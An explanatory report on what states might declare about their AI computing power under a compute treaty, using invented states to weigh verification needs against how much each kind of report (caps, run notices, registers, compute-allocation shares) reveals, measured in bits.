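# What States Should Report Under a Compute Treaty, and at What Resolution

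## What a compute report is, and why states hesitate to give one

A compute report is a government's statement to other governments about the computing power that it, its companies or its armed forces use for artificial intelligence. Researchers and officials discuss such reports because some proposed AI agreements would limit how many specialised chips a country may have, or require it to tell others before a very large AI project begins. Other governments can hardly judge whether a state is complying unless it gives them some figure or fact. But a rival that reads "four million chips" learns a good deal about the state's strength, as well as whether it is within the limit.

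### Chips, FLOP and training runs

"Compute" means the computing capacity or computing work used to train and run AI models. Capacity is how fast a set of chips can calculate, and work is how much calculating they have done. Work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second.

AI models run on chips that do huge numbers of these operations in parallel. The H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, does about 10^15 FLOP (a million billion) per second at 16-bit precision, meaning with numbers stored in 16 binary digits. Countries and companies own chips of many makes and ages, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, equal to 10^15 FLOP per second at that precision. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two, and an old chip with a quarter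 of the speed counts as a quarter. A data centre with 1,000 of the fast chips and 4,000 of the old ones has 3,000 H100-equivalents.

Developers use this capacity for training and inference. A training run, which often lasts months, produces or improves a model by feeding it data and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference is running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chip can do either, and its operator can switch between them without moving it.

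The size of a training run is its total FLOP, which is capacity multiplied by time. If 100,000 H100-equivalents ran at full rated speed for 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, they would do 10^5 × 10^15 × 10^7 = 10^27 FLOP. Real runs fall well short of the rated speed. At half speed, the same run would take 232 days.

### Why proposals centre on compute

Models also depend on data, algorithms and skilled people, and a treaty could in principle regulate any of these. The case for choosing compute is mostly practical. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the main reasons. Training the most capable models takes huge amounts of compute, which by the Board's account have doubled roughly every six months for a decade. The chips sit in large data centres, which are far easier to find than a dataset or a piece of code. A supplier can decline to ship a chip, whereas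 anyone can copy an algorithm and send it abroad in seconds. Chips can also be counted and their speed measured. Few firms make them, and one manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

That last point may matter most for a reporting treaty, because when nearly all the relevant chips come from one company's factories, production and sales records provide an outside check on a state's report. A similar check on data or ideas would be hard to find.

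Compute is still an imperfect thing to regulate, though treaty designers accept it as a rough measure because they can check it. Governments can physically control chips, which appeals to these designers but also makes chips a matter of dispute, since some countries already restrict exports of them. Chip totals also track AI ability only loosely. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes Chinese researchers as very inventive despite having far less computing power than their American counterparts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if inspectors could prove that a developer trained a model within a set limit on operations, someone would still have to show that the limit reduces the danger that worried governments.

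### Declaring and verifying

A declaration is a state's own report of a figure or fact that the treaty requires. The declaring state makes the report, and the reading state receives it and draws conclusions from it. Verification is everything the reading state, or a joint treaty body, does to find out whether the declaration is true. If a government declares 4.0 million H100-equivalents, verification means finding out whether it actually has 4.3 million.

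The UN Scientific Advisory Board says plainly that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. But declarations give inspectors specific claims to test, and a treaty can make refusing to cooperate an offence in itself. Baker and colleagues cite nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors may presume that a state refusing to cooperate is hiding a real violation.

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses of compute and searching for undeclared ones. For declared uses, inspectors would confirm that a model and its outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. Searching for undeclared uses means accounting for all the work done in known data centres and looking for hidden data centres or hidden collections of chips, which even a perfectly accurate report on known sites would not help find.

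Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors that record measures such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. Those that rely on hardware could probably be evaded until engineers solve several open problems. The expert estimates that the Board gathered on hardware verification range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to complete impossibility, so the Board expects an early regime to begin with self-reports, cryptographic audit trails (records that are hard to falsify), or both.

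This order of events explains much of the hesitation. An honest state hands over a true figure on the first day and receives one it cannot yet check. If it also holds back its own AI development while its rival cheats, it falls behind, and Baker and colleagues see fear of this as a main reason states would want verification. Stronger checking also worries states, because the inspectors and devices that confirm a report could expose models, data and code. The Board warns that even location and capacity figures could reveal strategically sensitive information.

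### What a state owns and what it runs

Compute reports can cover ownership or use. An ownership report gives the number of chips a country, company or site has. This number changes slowly, as new machines arrive and operators retire old ones, and an inspector can in principle check it by walking through the building. A use report describes what the chips did, for example that a company began a training run of a certain size in March, or that a data centre ran only inference all year.

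How chips are used is much harder to see from outside. Power meters can show that a data centre's chips are busy, but the Board notes that they cannot show what the chips are computing. So proposals for use reports often rely on someone closer to the work. In one that the Board describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the chips would confirm the notice before granting access.

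Renting also separates the owner of a chip from its user. A developer in one country can train a model on machines in a second country that belong to a company from a third. The Board lists this as a way around verification schemes that depend on where chips are. Governments already treat it as a problem. AsiaOne, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), reported that the US Commerce Department moved in mid-November to tighten restrictions on advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. A treaty that counts chips therefore has to settle whether a rented chip counts toward the total of the state where it is located, its owner's state or its user's state. Otherwise two governments might both declare the same chip, or no government might declare it.

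Checking a report of compute use can also require a report of capacity. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the compute in all declared uses with the total that the chips could have delivered, since a large gap would suggest undeclared work. A state that wants credit for honest reports of use may therefore have to reveal more about its chips than a simple cap would require.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

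No treaty yet obliges any state to report its compute to another. Governments do collect reports at home. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites rules or initiatives in the EU, the United States and China that require developers to document the capacities of their systems. These reports go from companies to their regulators, and rival states exchange nothing comparable.

The United States and China agreed to a governmental dialogue on AI after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An earlier channel, opened in Geneva in May 2024, had not survived the change of US administration. China's Commerce Ministry then said that a first AI dialogue had taken place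 within trade consultations, according to the Global Times's *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to the United States in September, the two sides agreed on another round in November and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

These talks concern testing methods, warnings and principles. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Trump also used the gathering to oppose global regulation that could constrain the technology. Neither government has announced any duty to declare chips or training runs. Sheehan wrote in July that binding agreements "with real teeth" were probably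 not possible for now, and little has happened since to suggest otherwise.

Researchers have gone further than the diplomats. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries might turn governance goals into concrete claims that each could check. A declared chip total is about as concrete as such a claim can get. The researchers consider verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that these mechanisms differ in maturity and need more testing.

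On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" covering human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). A country can report an incident to other governments without revealing how many chips it has.

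### An invented treaty and three invented states

There are no real compute declarations to study, so this report applies the reporting methods to made-up numbers. The treaty and the states are also invented.

The treaty caps each state at 5 million H100-equivalents and requires notice of any training run above 10^27 FLOP. State A has 4.0 million H100-equivalents at 40 sites, the largest of which holds 800,000. State B reads the reports. State C is a small country with three operators and 375,000 H100-equivalents. To keep the arithmetic simple, every chip is located in the state that counts it, and nobody rents chips across a border. Each declaring state knows its own true figures, given here, but State B knows only what the others report or what it can find out for itself.

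The last column below shows how long each holder would take to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP using all its chips at full rated speed. At half speed, each time doubles.

| Holder | H100-equivalents | Days to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| State A, largest operator | 1,600,000 | 7 |
| State A, next largest operator | 1,000,000 | 12 |
| State A, third operator | 600,000 | 19 |
| State A, ten small firms together | 700,000 | 165 for a firm of average size |
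| State A, armed forces | 100,000 | 116 |
| State C, largest operator | 300,000 | 39 |
| State C, middle operator | 60,000 | 193 |
| State C, smallest operator | 15,000 | 772 |

Each rule in the treaty has a compliance question, a yes-or-no question whose answer shows whether a state is following the rule. For the cap, the question is whether a state's total is at or below 5 million. State A is a million below the cap, and State C has 7.5 percent of the allowed total. For the notice rule, the question is whether anyone in the country has carried out a run above 10^27 FLOP without reporting it, which cannot be determined from the totals. Even in State C, the largest operator could complete a run that large in under six weeks at full speed. State A's chips could in theory complete about 126 such runs in a year or spend the whole year on inference, and its ownership report would be the same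 in both cases.

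## How to measure what a report gives away

State A's chip report only needs to show State B whether the total is at or below 5 million, but most reports would reveal more. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this kind of extra disclosure is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their arms, and their model shows when a deal is possible despite it. Research on warhead inspection offers a way to measure how much extra a report discloses.

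### The least and the most monitoring a deal can bear

In the model, one state might secretly arm and another might monitor it. In each of infinitely many periods, they divide something worth 1. The monitoring state either offers a division or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to let monitors in and whether to accept the offer. It can then spend k on a secret attempt to arm, which succeeds within the period with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ.

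Letting monitors in raises τ. It may also improve the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors see things they were not sent to inspect. Coe and Vaynman also count voluntary reports as a form of access, since the state reading them may infer what the reporting state meant to keep secret.

A deal has to meet two conditions. The "transparency requirement" is that cheating must not pay:

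δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. G is how much better off the arming state would be with its new arms than after detection and punishment. The state gets G with probability λ, and the attempt costs it k. The factor δ, a little below 1, discounts gains that arrive one period later. S, on the left-hand side, is the value the deal saves by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict, so it is the most the monitoring state could offer as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because the model assumes new arms can't be hidden, or if the attempt fails and the monitors notice. The smallest τ that satisfies the inequality is the least monitoring the deal can work with.

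That minimum depends on how much cheating would matter. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a technically proficient state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when the state already has a hundred. A cap of 5 million H100-equivalents resembles the limit of a hundred, since a state that hid 50,000 chips above the cap would have only 1 percent more than it was allowed.

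The "security requirement" is that monitoring must not make breaking the deal too attractive:

1 + δW + δE − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is what the monitoring state could expect from a conflict after looking inside the other state. E is what the arming state could expect next period if it expelled the monitors and then tried to arm. The 1 is the value of the current period, and the right-hand side is the total value of all periods. If the two sides' alternatives add up to more than that total, no division of it can satisfy both. W grows with access, so the inequality fails above some level of access. A deal exists only if that level is at least as high as the minimum access that transparency requires.

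If access did not raise W, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. A state with nothing else to hide could let the inspectors in. For compute, τ is State B's chance of catching an excess over the cap, and W includes whatever State B could do with State A's figures. Reporting in bands, adding noise and stating only whether a limit was crossed all aim to keep W low without lowering τ too much.

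The model leaves out the cost of monitoring, which would matter for chips. It also leaves out false alarms, which could arise because even an honest chip count can be wrong. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results, but a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. They also assume that exposure never helps the monitored state, reasoning that it would already have published any information that did.

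### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman compare the model with three cases that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. The first is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. The regime had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction was at sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and guarded him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was backing attempts to overthrow Saddam. On captured tapes, he and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

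Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A compute treaty that adopted the nuclear inspectors' presumption against uncooperative states could lead to the same mistake. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off, but the tapes can't show whether they are right.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not air or land forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could check the limits through spies and newspapers, without inspectors. Civilian aircraft factories, by contrast, could quickly switch to military production. Intrusive inspections of Germany after 1919 had shown that limits on air and land forces could be verified, but Britain refused to accept similar inspections. The Admiralty wrote in 1932 that some stocks of war material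 had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain also feared that France would stop believing its promise of protection against Germany. A state with few chips may have the same worry, so a low figure can be as sensitive as a high one.

Cold War talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks later succeeded once satellites could verify compliance. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller mobile missiles that the INF Treaty eliminated. In the first round of INF talks (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because of what Soviet inspectors would see. In the second round (1985 to 1987), negotiators narrowed the access. At one production facility, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type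 without revealing the design of the others. The result was a yes-or-no answer to a compliance question, as a threshold statement would be.

The archives are good evidence that officials thought in these terms. But Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, so the cases can't reliably show how often the trade-off blocks a deal. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines a wider set of 24 military technologies. Arms control failed for almost every technology that was both hard to tell from its civilian version and widespread across the economy and the armed forces, including drones and cyber weapons. AI chips have both features. A cap on all chips avoids the need to tell military chips from civilian ones, but State A's report would still cover its companies and its armed forces.

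### Measuring disclosure in bits

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements on six features, including the depth of inspectors' access and their independence. A state deciding whether to sign also needs to know how much the other side would learn.

Macdonald and Kemp (2018), in *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols*, propose a way to measure what an inspection gives away in disarmament, where an owner has to show that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. A good inspection accepts real warheads, rejects hoaxes and keeps the design secret. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) sets much the same goals. By analogy, a good compute report would show whether a state complies and reveal little else.

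The measure compares the inspector's beliefs with the truth before and after an inspection. Let p0 be the probability that the inspector gave to the true value beforehand, and p1 the probability afterwards. Then

learning = log2(p1/p0)

and the unit is the bit. One bit means that the inspector now gives the truth twice as much probability as before, and two bits mean four times as much. If a misleading measurement pushes the inspector away from the truth, learning is negative.

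A more common approach uses a quantity called entropy to measure how much more certain the inspector becomes. Macdonald and Kemp object that an inspector can become very certain of a wrong answer, which the owner would probably not consider a leak. In their simulations of up to 100 measurements on each of 10,000 warheads, their measure had a correlation of 0.88 with the error in the inspector's best guess, compared with 0.45 for entropy. They then scrambled the readings with a secret key, so that the inspector's estimate settled on a wrong value. The inspector still appeared to learn steadily when measured by entropy, while Macdonald and Kemp's measure fell in almost every case.

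The owner wants to know the expected learning before agreeing to anything. For a class of objects that differ from one another, Macdonald and Kemp show that it has two parts:

expected learning = mutual information + correction of the prior

Mutual information is how much someone would learn from a reading if they already knew how the objects vary but not which one was on the table. The owner can calculate it without guessing anything about the inspector. The correction is the extra amount an inspector learns by starting with a wrong idea of what the readings would look like. It is never negative, so the average leak is at least the mutual information and has no general maximum.

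To illustrate the split, suppose that 10 of State A's 40 sites hold more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that State A answers yes or no for each site. Each answer would give an average of 0.81 bits to a reader who already knew that a quarter of them would be yes. If State B instead expected half of them to be yes, the correction would add 0.19 bits, for a total of 1 bit per site. Calculating directly also gives 1 bit, because State B assigned each answer a probability of one half.

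### The arithmetic for State A's total

When State A reports a single national total, the mutual information term is zero, because it depends on differences between objects and there is only one State A. Everything State B learns is therefore a correction of its prior. If the report is true and State B believes it, the formula becomes log2(1/p), where p is the probability State B had assigned to receiving that report.

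Suppose State A's true total is 4.0 million H100-equivalents. State B thinks the total lies between 1.25 and 10 million, and it assigns a probability of one third to each of the three doublings in that range (1.25 to 2.5, 2.5 to 5, and 5 to 10 million). Within a doubling, it considers equal percentage steps equally likely, so it thinks a total between 2.5 and 2.75 million is as likely as one between 4.0 and 4.4 million.

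A report of "under 5 million" leaves two of the three doublings possible, so State B learns log2(3/2) = 0.58 bits. A band from 2.5 to 5 million leaves one, so State B learns log2(3) = 1.58 bits. A figure accurate to within 1 percent places the total between 3.96 and 4.04 million, an interval log2(4.04/3.96) = 0.0289 of a doubling wide. Three doublings divided by 0.0289 is 104, so State B learns log2(104) = 6.70 bits.

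Because bits add, we can easily separate the information needed to check compliance with the cap from the rest. All three reports include the 0.58 bits that show whether a state complies. The band reveals 1 bit more, and the precise figure reveals 6.1 bits more.

But the answer depends heavily on what State B already believes, which State A does not know. The table repeats the calculation for two other priors. In one, State B expects a weak rival and assigns the three doublings probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent. In the other, open-source estimates have already placed the total between 3.5 and 4.5 million.

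| Report (true total 4.0 million) | Each doubling equally likely | State B expects a small total | State B has a good estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Under 5 million" | 0.58 bits | 0.07 bits | 0 bits |
| Band, 2.5 to 5 million | 1.58 bits | 2.74 bits | 0 bits |
| Figure good to 1 percent | 6.70 bits | 7.85 bits | 3.65 bits |

The band does State A no harm if its rival already has good estimates, and the most harm if the rival underestimates it. So a state has the strongest reason to report coarsely when others have missed its strength, or its weakness, as with Britain in 1932.

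All of these figures also assume that State B believes the report. Suppose that after reading the band, State B thinks there is an even chance that State A would have declared it whatever the real total. State B then learns 1 bit instead of 1.58. An inspection that confirmed the declaration would supply the other 0.58 bits, so verification makes a report both more useful and more revealing.

### What bits miss

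A count of bits ignores how sensitive each fact is. If State B thought each of the 40 sites equally likely to hold the chips of State A's armed forces, telling it which one does would give away log2(40) = 5.3 bits. That is less than the 6.7 bits in the precise total, but a general would probably much rather disclose the total. Macdonald and Kemp address this by letting the owner weight each fact and add up the weighted scores. The owner would probably keep the weights private, because they would reveal what it most wants to hide.

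The number of bits a report gives about the total is also a poor guide to how it affects the reader's decision. Suppose State B has 3 million H100-equivalents and wants to know only whether State A has more. On the evenly spread prior, State B gives this a 58 percent probability. State A does have more, but a report of "under 5 million" lowers the probability to 37 percent. State B has learned 0.58 bits about the total but moved 0.65 bits away from the truth on the question it cares about. The band raises the probability to 74 percent, and the precise figure answers the question.

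Other measures start from the reader's purpose. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), a paper on what communication between AI agents leaks, lists two. Min-entropy leakage measures how much a report improves the reader's single best guess, and g-leakage lets the analyst specify what the reader is trying to achieve. State A would still have to guess that purpose.

It could avoid guessing by counting the different announcements that a reporting scheme allows. *Market tallies* (2026), which asks how little a market must make public for efficient trade, uses this count and compares it with expected information. The two measures can favour different schemes. A scheme with three possible announcements, one 98 percent likely and the others 1 percent each, conveys 0.16 bits on average, while a scheme with two equally likely announcements conveys a full bit. The first therefore gives away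 less by expected information, and the second gives away less by the count. The count needs no prior, but it does not limit how much a reader can learn from a particular report. A three-band scheme conveys at most 1.58 bits on average to a reader whose prior is right, but in the table a State B that expected a small total learned 2.74 bits.

### When the reader gets better at reading

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers a US-China agreement that would require advance notice of training runs above a set size, much as the invented treaty does. Analysts could use the same tools that could catch an undeclared run to draw conclusions from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of aggregate reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outage records might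 show how reliable a country's computing base is. Analysts could combine either with satellite images, power use, hiring and publications. They could also keep old reports until they had better tools, so a state has to consider what its declarations might reveal years later.

Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. A state that fears such inferences restricts the data it hands over, which leaves the other side less sure of compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and revives the original fear. Better analysis recovers some of the lost ability to detect cheating, but also makes it harder to put an upper limit on what the data reveals, so it can leave less room for agreement.

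A better-informed reader learns less about the total from a precise report, 3.65 bits instead of 6.70. The danger is that a skilled analyst can also infer facts the report does not state, such as a laboratory's schedule, that a less skilled one would miss. Better tools can also make an agreement easier to reach, as satellites did for SALT I. Daley accepts that new technology can let states verify more while intruding less, but says this is only half of what must be weighed.

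His main remedy is "filterability". Monitoring should keep the answer about compliance technically and institutionally separate from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Before a treaty relied on a monitoring channel, the treaty's technical body would specify what the channel could reveal beyond compliance. It would then test whether someone could learn more by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data.

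*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) shows what such a limit might look like. An AI auditor examines private files inside secure hardware and gives the outside party only true-or-false answers. A cap on the number of questions limits the leak to about 80 bits per session. That is still enough to reveal roughly twelve national totals at 1 percent precision, so the choice of permitted questions matters as much as the cap.

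Daley also cites recent work on minimal disclosure that shows how to measure and reduce leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He thinks this work does not establish filterability for a whole treaty regime facing a hostile state. Whether compute monitoring can achieve that is still conjecture, he writes, and no safeguard on the reports themselves can limit what intelligence agencies work out from other sources.

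## Which figures each kind of treaty rule needs

A safe way to design a report is to start with the rule it serves and identify the least information that would answer whether a state is complying. A treaty may require more, usually so that someone can check the answer, but negotiators can then see what the extra detail is for.

The table does this for five kinds of rule. Each answer covers a fixed period, such as a year.

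| Rule | Compliance question | Least informative answer | What else the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips held | Is the state's total at or below the cap? | Yes or no | Nothing about how far below |
| Cap on the size of a run | Did any run exceed the limit? | Yes or no, for the whole country | Nothing about how large the biggest run was |
| Notice before a large run | Did the state announce every run above the limit before it began? | A notice that a run above the limit is about to start | How many large runs the country starts, and when |
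| Limit on the share of compute spent on AI research | Is research at or below the agreed share? | Yes or no, for each company | Nothing about the company's size, but a published percentage would also show its priorities |
| Ban on unregistered clusters | Is every cluster above a set size on the register? | A list of sites, held by a joint body | The location of every site, to whoever can read the list |

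The three limits need only a yes-or-no report, because the report is just evidence of what a state has or does. The notice and registration rules need more detail, because they require the report itself. A state that said only "we have registered everything" would not have met the registration rule.

### Limits on chips and on runs

Under the invented treaty's cap of 5 million H100-equivalents, State A and State C would make the same statement, although State A has more than ten times as many chips.

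Real proposals tend to limit training instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the leading edge in August 2025. It does not cap chip holdings, but its governing council, initially the United States and China, could limit annual production of AI chips. That limit could rely on reports from the few manufacturers.

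The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training (further training of an existing model). A run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could therefore be legal for building a new model but illegal for modifying an existing one. To show compliance, a state would have to declare which kind of run it was, as well as that no run exceeded 10^24 FLOP.

The declaration is easy to make and hard to check. The draft's solution is to monitor every group of chips that could complete a banned run in a reasonable time. The smallest such group is

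N = F / (s × u × t)

where F is the limit in FLOP, s is the speed of one H100-equivalent (10^15 FLOP per second), u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice and t is how long a cheat would be willing to wait. The draft allows unmonitored groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 of them would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

For the invented treaty's threshold of 10^27 FLOP and a wait of one year, the formula gives about 32,000 H100-equivalents at full speed and 63,000 at half speed. Inspectors would have to watch State C's largest operator, which has 300,000, in either case. They would have to watch the middle operator, which has 60,000, only if chips run at full speed, and wouldn't have to watch the smallest, which has 15,000, in either case. Inspectors can therefore use records of who owns large clusters to identify where an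 undeclared run could take place. These records don't rule out a run spread over several small clusters, so the draft forbids owners to network small groups of chips into larger ones and restricts research on training across scattered sites.

### Notice of a run, and how much the draft requires

A bare notice would disclose only that someone in the country is about to start a run above the limit. Such notices would still reveal how often the country trains large models, and naming the operator would reveal more. Suppose State B considers every chip in State A equally likely to be used for the run. Naming the largest operator, which has 40 percent of the chips, would then reveal 1.3 bits of information, while naming the armed forces, which have 2.5 percent, would reveal 5.3 bits. The name doesn't affect the answer to the compliance question, although an inspector matching notices to data centres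 would want it. A secretariat, meaning a jointly run treaty body that receives and checks declarations, could keep the name and pass on only the notice.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires far more. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP, a state must give the Coalition Technical Body, which serves as the secretariat, all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list and approve the run in writing. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model during and after training.

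Most of this is unrelated to giving notice. The draft restricts how developers may train models as well as how much compute they may use, and the code and data are for checking the methods. The duty would also apply widely. At full speed, State C's smallest operator could complete 10^22 FLOP in 11 minutes, so it would have to submit its code and data before any training job that used all its chips for longer than that.

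The draft protects this material at the site. Staff of the technical body can see data only under supervision, with a log of who saw what, and inspectors may not take data or storage devices away. The technical body must also take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, and data centres that matter for national security can have more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. But another article obliges the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Read literally, that includes any copies of models.

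These safeguards would therefore protect secrets better from outsiders than from the two states most likely to want them. A smaller member such as State C would reveal its clusters to both states, but the article gives it no matching right to see theirs. Daley's proposal would instead separate the answer about compliance from everything else the monitors collect.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They expect the United States and China to insist on judging compliance for themselves, and they are probably right. The models the two countries would expose are less capable than the best ones. Even so, the draft shows how a treaty can require far more information than the minimum, partly because it has more rules and partly because its members don't trust a joint body to check compliance.

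### What a register has to contain

The draft requires each state to submit a register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and to update it at least every 90 days. Each entry gives the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the interconnects that link them. The state must also announce any planned transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval.

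*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a duty to report the locations, specifications and unique identifiers of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to an international organisation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners would register their chips with a central regulator and update the entry whenever they sold any.

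Inspectors need only the location to judge compliance, since they just have to know whether a cluster they find is on the list. The other entries mostly help with verification. Reporting the number of chips makes it harder to hide extra ones at a registered site, and serial numbers could stop a state from showing inspectors the same chips in two places. Interconnect entries are more informative. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster links than inference, so these entries suggest which clusters a state could use to train a large model.

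A full register would also reveal the exact total. If State A gave one to State B, State B could add up the 40 entries and get 4.0 million, even if State A had stated only that the total was under 5 million. State B would see, too, that the largest site holds 800,000.

The secretariat could instead keep the register to itself and answer queries. State B would send the coordinates of a data centre it had found, and the secretariat would say whether the site was registered. State B would learn nothing about sites it had not found. But it would have to trust the secretariat and could not look through the register for suspicious gaps.

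How much a register reveals also depends on what rivals can already see. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Ten of State A's sites hold more than 100,000, so State B would probably learn little from their locations. It would learn more from the locations of the small clusters, but it would also find it hardest to check whether that part of the list was complete.

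States have accepted such registers for more dangerous things than chips. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their declared strategic arms. The agreement to exchange this information was classified, so each side revealed its sites to its main rival but not to the public.

### What a share of compute hides and what it shows

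The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants companies to report how they divide their compute among uses. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any plan to slow AI development needs these records, checked by outside auditors. The proposal is aimed at companies, so under a treaty each government would have to impose it on its own companies.

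*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would report its compute use. The company logs every job on its chips, recording the GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) and details such as the user, the model and the data. It converts hours on different chips to a common unit and separates the jobs that make AI more capable from the rest. Then it publishes the percentage of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks. In one example, 64 percent goes to capabilities research and development, 19 percent goes to serving customers, and 7 percent is idle. Safety research and misuse checks account for most of the remainder.

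The percentages could support a cap. In a post the next day, Larsen and Dean suggest limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

A percentage of compute doesn't show the amount used. If State A's largest operator and an average small firm there both reported using 15 percent of their compute for capabilities research, the operator would be using 240,000 H100-equivalents and the small firm 10,500.

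A share still shows how a company uses its compute. If research rises from 40 to 60 percent while customer service falls, a reader can guess that a new model is coming. Idle compute includes new machines not yet in use, so a jump in the idle share could point to a recent delivery.

The supporting material reveals more. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the ratios they use to convert one chip into another, and to describe around 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random but favoring larger ones. If the draws were independent, a project that used a tenth of the compute outside capabilities research would have a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once. The descriptions help readers spot research that a company has put in the wrong category, but they also reveal its largest projects to competitors.

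Anyone who knows the total can convert a share into an amount, and totals are sometimes public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers, which is less than $3 billion. Similarly, if State A declared a total of 4.0 million chips and a national research share of 15 percent, State B would know that about 600,000 were used for research.

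The reported share also has to be a fraction of the same total that the cap applies to. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included compute allocation among three measures that the company plans to have outside evaluators verify. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic chose it partly because compute is among the easiest inputs to AI research to verify. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, over one week, safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, and research led by AI took about 12 percent. Neither figure would show whether Anthropic was complying with a 15 percent cap, because both are fractions of its research compute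 and the cap applies to all its compute.

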